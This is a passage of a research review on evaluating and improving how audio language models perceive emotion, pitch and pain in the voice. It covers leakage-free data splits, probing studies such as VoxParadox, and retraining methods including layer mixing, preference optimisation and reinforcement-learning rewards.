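Researchers should set aside some speakers for testing before doing anything else to the data. They should then use only the training clips to make altered copies and to calculate any averages used to adjust the features. *Beyond Accuracy* also recommends publishing scores for shared and new speakers side by side.

In conversations, keeping the test speaker out of the training data may not be enough. Wu, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *EMO-SUPERB*, point out that a clip of one speaker often contains some of the other's speech, because people interrupt and talk over each other. They therefore keep both partners in the same part of the split, and they provide standard splits of this kind for six collections. The guidelines from Antoniou and colleagues are weaker, because they recommend testing on one IEMOCAP speaker at a time, training on eight of the other nine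 and using the last to tune the model. Unless that last speaker is the test speaker's partner, the model will train on the partner's side of the same conversations.

A split can also separate speakers only partially. *LuxEmo* (2026), a collection of Luxembourgish speech, puts all of a speaker's clips from one episode in the same set. This prevents the model from training on one part of a conversation and being tested on another, but a speaker who appears in two episodes could still be in both the training and test sets.

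### Safeguards for scripts

Researchers who compare words with voice need to test models on lines, as well as speakers, that are absent from the training data. Comparing individual lines would catch more of the repetition than searching for identical dialogues. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) found no matches between the training and test dialogues of IEMOCAP because its search required every line to be the same and in the same order. The same search found 134 copies among the 1,000 test dialogues of another collection, DailyDialog.

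Researchers should also report scripted and improvised speech separately, as Antoniou and colleagues recommend, since the average can hide a large difference.

The people who record a collection can prevent some of the problem. The Thai team used three sets of improvised scenes and reused some situations with different emotions. A hotel guest is angry in one scene and happy in another, so a model can't learn that talk about hotels means anger.

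### Safeguards for recording conditions

The best protection is to record examples of every label in every room, with the same equipment and microphone distance. When that isn't possible, as with podcasts, researchers can note where each clip came from and hold out whole programmes or sites for testing. They can also train a classifier on only the silences. If it does clearly better than always giving the most common label, they should find out why before trusting any score from the full recordings.

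Removing noise is a useful second check, but Jouaiti and Ma's mixed results show that it doesn't reliably fix the problem. The automated search for recurring sounds works by silencing short segments of audio clips, so it might find a slamming door or an audience's laughter but would probably miss a faint hiss that runs through the whole recording.

Small collections may not have enough clips to hold out speakers, lines and rooms at once. Pepino and colleagues had to test on a single script to separate two of the three. Researchers can instead hold out each factor separately and report every score, then confirm the result on a collection with different speakers, words and microphones.

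## Where inside a model is vocal information lost, and can training restore it?

Audio language models tend to judge a voice by the words, as LISTEN and EMIS found, even though their speech encoders receive the whole sound. Research with probes suggests this happens because some vocal information fades on its way through the model and the language model often doesn't use what is left. Further training can correct much of this. It raised one model's accuracy from 17% to 65% on a test in which speakers make false statements about their own voices. But because the statements are always false, the test can't show how the retrained model treats speakers who tell the truth.

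A recording passes through three components before the model answers. The speech encoder turns the audio into vectors through a series of layers, often about 30. A projector converts the final vectors into the language model's input format. The language model then processes them with the user's question through its own layers and writes the answer. Information about a tremble in the voice could disappear at any of these stages, or it could survive to the last layer without affecting the answer.

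### False statements about the voice

Pang and colleagues built a test called VoxParadox from 2,000 synthetic clips, 200 for each of ten tasks. In every clip, the words describe the sound incorrectly, and the correct answer depends on the sound. For example, an elderly-sounding speaker claims to be a child, or several speakers say that only one person is talking. In the tasks on pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, each clip contains three versions of a sentence such as "I am speaking at a high pitch", and the model has to identify their order, such as low, high, medium.

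On average across 12 models, 15.3% of answers matched the voice and 64.3% matched the false claim. People who judged a sample of 200 clips by the voice were right 80.9% of the time overall, but only 56% for intonation and 61% for emotion.

Guessing would score about 28% if the gender question has two options and the others have four, as in the published examples. Most of the models scored lower because the words led them to one particular wrong answer.

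Pang and colleagues also tested seven of the models on clips played backwards, in which the words were unintelligible. For tasks that depend on order, such as intonation, they reversed the correct answers too. The table shows results for six of the seven. The other, SALMONN, often gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

| Model | Matches voice | Matches false claim | Matches voice, reversed | Matches false claim, reversed |
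|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 30.9% | 29.8% | 33.6% | 30.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 17.4% | 68.5% | 38.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 14.9% | 70.3% | 35.0% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-Audio | 19.0% | 69.6% | 41.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 8.6% | 81.6% | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.7% | 60.5% | 39.9% | 21.0% |

Much of this improvement would occur even if the models used no information from the voice. A model that followed the false words, then guessed once it could no longer recognize them, would rise to about 28%. Only the improvement above that level is evidence that the models used the sound. That improvement is about 11 percentage points for Audio Flamingo 3 and about 16 for GPT-4o Audio.

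Audio Flamingo 2 had the highest average score on the original clips. Pang and colleagues suggest this may be because its encoder learned by matching sounds to written descriptions instead of by transcribing speech. But the model's average depends heavily on the gender task, where it got 99% of the questions right. It averaged 23% on the other nine tasks, including 0% on emotion. Other models also did well on single tasks, with Kimi-Audio getting 79% on emotion and Gemini 2.5 Flash getting 92.5% on counting speakers.

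### What probes recovered along the way

To find where vocal information was lost, Pang and colleagues trained probes on every second layer of Audio Flamingo 3. The probes were much more accurate than the model's answers. For pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, they were often most accurate in the early or middle layers of the encoder and less accurate near its end. Accuracy often dropped again at the projector. For speaker identity, however, probe accuracy rose in the later layers of the language model while the model's answers remained poor, so the information reached the language model but was not used in its answers.

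Some of these probes could have succeeded by using the words. In VoxParadox, every speaker who claims to be a woman has a man's voice, and vice versa, so a probe could identify the speaker's gender by detecting the word "female" and answering "male". The same shortcut was available for emotion, where the researchers paired happy with sad and angry with neutral. But Pang and colleagues repeated the analysis on tasks built from VoxCeleb2, a collection of natural speech in which speakers don't systematically misdescribe themselves. Again, the probes did better than the model on many tasks, and several cues weakened late in the encoder or at the projector.

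Koduru and colleagues found a different pattern in recordings of seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing. They tested each probe on a speaker it had not been trained on.

| Model | Probe, best encoder layer | Probe, after projector | Probe, last language-model layer | Model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 82% | 79% | 79% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 85% | 81% | 74% | 54% |

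Here the probes did best about two-thirds of the way through the encoder, and the projector removed little information. Qwen2-Audio kept slightly more information about style in its last layer than Qwen2.5-Omni did, yet its answers were much worse. A model can therefore answer poorly even when it retains most of the information.

The gap between the probes and the models' answers exaggerates how much information the models failed to use. The probes learned from labelled examples of the seven styles and could choose only among them, while the models described the tone in their own words. For instance, Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called sad speech "sleepy", which counted as an error even though the model may have detected the low energy in the voice.

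Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's better answers to its training to produce speech as well as text, which would favor preserving vocal information. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in their projectors and probably in their training data. The advantage also disappears on VoxParadox, where Qwen2.5-Omni's answers matched the voice only 8% of the time, compared with 15% for Qwen2-Audio. Most sentences in the style recordings make no claim about the speaker's tone. When a sentence did make one, such as "I am really, really happy", all the models Koduru and colleagues tested gave the same answer whatever the style. Qwen2.5-Omni seems to use the voice mainly when the words don't supply an answer.

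### From readable to used

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) identifies individual units linked to particular emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Switching off the units for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion, and amplifying them made the model more likely to name it. These units influence the models' answers, but the result doesn't show whether they respond to emotion in the voice, in the words or in both.

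*Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) uses a method that could help show where a model loses vocal information. The researchers choose clips on which Qwen3-Omni answers correctly with the sound and incorrectly when the sound is blanked out. They then copy the vectors from one group of layers in the successful run into the unsuccessful one. If the answer becomes correct, those vectors carried information that the model could use. To isolate the voice, researchers could copy vectors between a calm and an angry recording of the same sentence, so that any change in the answer would have to come from the delivery.

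### Pain in the voice

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* examines a subtler cue, pain in the voice, using the recordings of people with a hand in cold or warm water. The collection has 4,658 clips from 51 speakers. Each speaker read neutral sentences and stated a pain rating aloud, so the researchers could compare pain audible only in the voice with pain stated in words.

All seven models did about as well as guessing on the neutral sentences but scored 89% to 99.7% on the spoken ratings. Giving them 20 labelled clips of the same speaker hardly helped.

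The neutral recordings did contain information about pain. A probe on Qwen2.5-Omni reached 74.1% on ten new speakers, and 45.0% at distinguishing mild, moderate and severe pain, where guessing would give 33.3%. Both results came from early in the model, and the 74.1% came from the first encoder layer, using a fairly complex network as the probe. A simple probe on the same layer scored 68.8%, and a conventional classifier using 88 acoustic measurements scored 65.7%. The encoder had done little processing by then, so the result mostly shows that pain was detectable in the recording. Accuracy then declined through the rest of the encoder and the language model. For the spoken ratings, it rose to nearly 100% and stayed there.

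Qwen2.5-Omni therefore lost information about pain early but kept information about speaking style well into the language model. A whisper or a laugh changes the sound drastically, while pain may make a sentence only slightly louder or tenser. An encoder trained largely for transcription may keep the large differences and discard the small ones. However, the two studies used different recordings and probes, which could also explain the different results.

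The last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni still contained a rough record of average pitch, but the model could not use it reliably. When researchers played it two copies of a clip whose pitch differed by 16 semitones, more than an octave, it identified the higher one only 60% of the time, not clearly better than guessing. People and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. Gemini was also right about loudness 96% of the time, but it was no better than Qwen2.5-Omni at recognising pain. It may not have connected pitch and loudness with pain, or it may have missed the smaller differences found in natural voices, since those in the listening test were deliberately extreme.

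### Which cues the pain probe used

The researchers also edited the clips to find out what the probe that scored 74.1% relied on. They aimed to change one property at a time by about one standard deviation of the speaker's normal variation. They compared each edited clip with a copy that had been run through the same software with no property changed. The sarcasm experiment, which raised pitch and lengthened pauses, lacked this control.

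For each property, the table shows its correlation with the speakers' pain ratings and its effect on the probe. The effect is the change in the probe's pain score, in standard deviations, when the property rises by one standard deviation. The last column shows how often raising and lowering the property changed the probe's answer.

| Property | Correlation with pain | Effect on probe | Answers changed (raised / lowered) |
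|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | 0.41 | +0.13 | 3% / 4% |
| Share of high-frequency energy | 0.02 to 0.20, depending on the measure | +0.62 | 22% / 18% |
| Length of pauses | about −0.10 | −0.68 | 31% / 24% |
| Average pitch | 0.05 | +0.19 | 11% / 18% |

Loudness correlated most strongly with pain but affected the probe much less than spectral balance or pauses did. Someone who saw only the correlations would probably have named loudness as the probe's main cue.

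The difference may have arisen because the probe was detecting vocal effort instead of volume. The researchers changed loudness by turning the volume up by 1 decibel or down by 2.

The result for pauses is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.44 to −0.11, and changing the pauses also shifted other measurements by up to four standard deviations. More importantly, these edits show which cues a probe used after researchers had trained it to detect pain, not which cues the audio language models use, since those models couldn't detect pain from the voice.

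Adding written measurements of vocal cues, such as loudness and pitch, to the prompt helped when the models compared two clips of the same speaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy at picking the clip recorded in pain rose from 52.4% to 82.2% when it received the measurements with the audio, and it scored 89.4% with the measurements alone. The model could evidently reason about the numbers, but this method bypasses the audio part of the model instead of repairing it. For single recordings, the measurements made almost no difference in the four models tested.

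### Giving the language model more of the encoder

Pang and colleagues tried to fix the model itself. Many vocal cues were clearest in the middle of the encoder, so they first gave Audio Flamingo 3's language model the outputs of two earlier encoder layers as well as the last. They trained only the new projectors and left the language model unchanged. The full model's VoxParadox score rose only from 17.4% to 19.8%, so giving the language model access to these cues was not enough.

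Their full remedy selects layers according to the question. A small text network reads the prompt, such as "Is the pitch high or low?", and assigns a weight to each of five encoder layers. The weights add up to 1. Each layer has its own projector, and the system adds the projected vectors together in proportion to the weights:

mixed audio = Σₗ αₗ Pₗ(Hₗ)

Here Hₗ is the output of encoder layer l, Pₗ is its projector and αₗ is its weight. The language model receives this mixture instead of only the last layer's output. The weights depend on the question, not the recording, so the system can use earlier layers for a question about pitch and later ones for a question about meaning.

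The researchers trained the projectors and the weighting network first, then the language model, and kept the encoder fixed throughout. They used more than a million clips, mostly labelled for pitch, speed, age, gender or emotion.

The last step was preference training, using a method called direct preference optimisation. For each of 20,000 questions about a voice, the researchers paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one. The training increases the probability of the correct answer relative to the wrong one, compared with a fixed copy of the model from before this step:

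loss = −log σ(β[log(p₊/p₋) − log(r₊/r₋)])

In this formula, p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the model in training gives the correct and wrong answers, and r₊ and r₋ are the same probabilities in the fixed copy. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is set to 0.1. Suppose that for an elderly voice, the copy gives "elderly" a probability of 20% and "child" 60%. If training changes these to 50% and 25%, the ratio of correct to wrong rises from one-third to two, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.61.

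The table separates the effects of the steps. The existing test is the paralinguistic part of MMSU, a general test of spoken language understanding.

| Version | Audio Flamingo 3: VoxParadox | Audio Flamingo 3: existing test | Qwen2-Audio: VoxParadox | Qwen2-Audio: existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.4% | 37.7% | 14.9% | 34.4% |
| Retrained without mixing | 34.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 49.4% |
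| Retrained with mixing | 60.0% | 54.1% | 68.7% | 65.2% |
| Mixing and preference training | 65.2% | 54.8% | 72.3% | 63.3% |

Mixing the layers made a large difference to both models, beyond the effect of the training data. Preference training added 4 to 5 points on VoxParadox but had little effect on the existing test, where Qwen2-Audio became slightly less accurate.

### Could a model learn to distrust the words?

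On VoxParadox, a model could do well by assuming that whatever a speaker says about the voice is false. For gender, this rule would score 100% without using the sound, and both retrained models did score 100%. A model following this rule would still be relying on the words, and it would fail whenever a woman truthfully said she was a woman. Preference training helped mainly on the test in which the words are always wrong. This would be expected if training had taught the models to disbelieve the speaker, but also if it had taught them to ignore misleading words.

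The training data make it unlikely that the model learned to reject whatever answer the words suggest. Pang and colleagues never trained it on VoxParadox, and most of their preference examples came from natural speech, where the words rarely mention the attribute in question. They also chose the wrong answers at random instead of always using the one the words suggested.

The retrained model's errors also suggest that its answers are still biased, on average, toward the false claim in the words. Audio Flamingo 3 got 34.8% of the clips wrong, and its answer matched the false claim on 22.6% of all clips, or about two-thirds of its errors. That share would be about one-third if the model ignored the words and chose evenly among three wrong options, and lower if it tended to avoid the claimed answer.

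A direct control would pair the same voices with true, neutral and false statements. The invented figures below are for a question with two possible answers, such as the speaker's gender.

| Invented model | True statement | Neutral words | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the voice | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows the words | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Does the opposite of the words | 0% | 50% | 100% |
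| Uses the voice but distrusts the words | 75% | 90% | 97% |

VoxParadox contains only the last condition. The first condition matters most for detecting distrust, because a model that has learned to distrust what the speaker says will do worse when the speaker tells the truth than when the words are neutral.

Training can also introduce an acoustic shortcut. The researchers altered the pitch, speed and volume of the training and test clips in the same way. Pitch-shifting software can leave traces, and the unaltered version in each clip is always the "medium" one, so a model might learn to recognise the editing instead of the pitch. After training, Qwen2-Audio got every pitch question right, compared with 87.5% for people. A shortcut could explain this score, but so could a computer's ability to measure pitch very precisely, and the gains on the existing test suggest that the models learned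 more than the software's traces. A test with speakers who naturally raise and lower their voices would help to settle the question.

A more serious risk for detecting threats or manipulation is that a model rewarded for attending to the voice may also do so when the question is about the words. After training, Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy rose by 17 points on the paralinguistic part of MMSU but fell by 0.8 on the whole test, so it must have got worse on the other questions. Pang and colleagues describe the overall change as minor, and the scores don't show that tone caused the new errors. They could check by asking the model, before and after training, whether harmless sentences contain a threat when an actor speaks them sternly.

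### Teaching prosody before emotion

In *EmotionThinker*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni to recognize vocal features before training it to reason about emotion. They used about 500 hours of speech, with tasks such as identifying the stressed word, naming the pitch level and ordering copies of a sentence by speed. The model's accuracy at judging pitch rose from 25.7% to 75.1%, and its accuracy for energy, speed, intonation and stress rose by 34 to 42 percentage points.

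The model's accuracy at recognising emotion, averaged over four collections, rose only from 50.8% to 52.6%. It could now describe the voice much better but made little use of this when naming the emotion.

Reinforcement learning had a larger effect. The model produced several answers to each question, each with written reasoning, and training favoured the ones with higher rewards:

reward = 0.3 × correct format + 1.0 × correct emotion + 0.5 × τ × quality of reasoning

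Rewarding only the format and the correct emotion raised accuracy to 62.9%. The full system, which used a second model to grade the reasoning, for example on whether it described the speaker, words and prosody accurately, reached 68.9%. This grade helped only when the researchers introduced it after the model had become reasonably accurate. When they used it from the start, accuracy was 62.8%.

The factor τ reduces the weight of the reasoning grade when wrong answers get higher reasoning grades than correct ones. If correct answers average 0.6 and wrong ones 0.8, τ is e^(−0.2), or about 0.82. Persuasive reasoning for a wrong emotion therefore still gets most of its usual reward, though less than the reward for a correct answer.

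All these versions start from the prosody-trained model, so comparing them doesn't show how much the prosody training contributed to the final accuracy. Accuracy rose by 32 points on IEMOCAP but only 5 on MELD, though both supplied training data. On RAVDESS, it rose from 64.8% to 71.6%. This is the clearest evidence that the model made better use of the voice, because the dataset was new to the model and its sentences don't reveal the emotion.

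The written reasoning is weaker evidence. GPT-4o wrote the training explanations from the transcript, the measured vocal cues and the correct emotion, and was told to pretend it didn't know the emotion. The explanations therefore justify a known answer. In one example, the trained model called a speaker sad, citing her low pitch and low energy as well as her complaint about standing in line for an hour. As with other models' explanations, the cues it cited may not have produced the answer.

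Such training could also reinforce stereotypes about how emotions sound. Wang and colleagues describe anger as typically high in energy with sharp intonation, and sadness as low and slow. A model that learns these patterns too rigidly could mistake cold, quiet anger for sadness. None of the four collections was designed to test for this or to pair words with a conflicting tone of voice. The control with true, neutral and false statements would therefore be useful here too, with emotions in place of gender.
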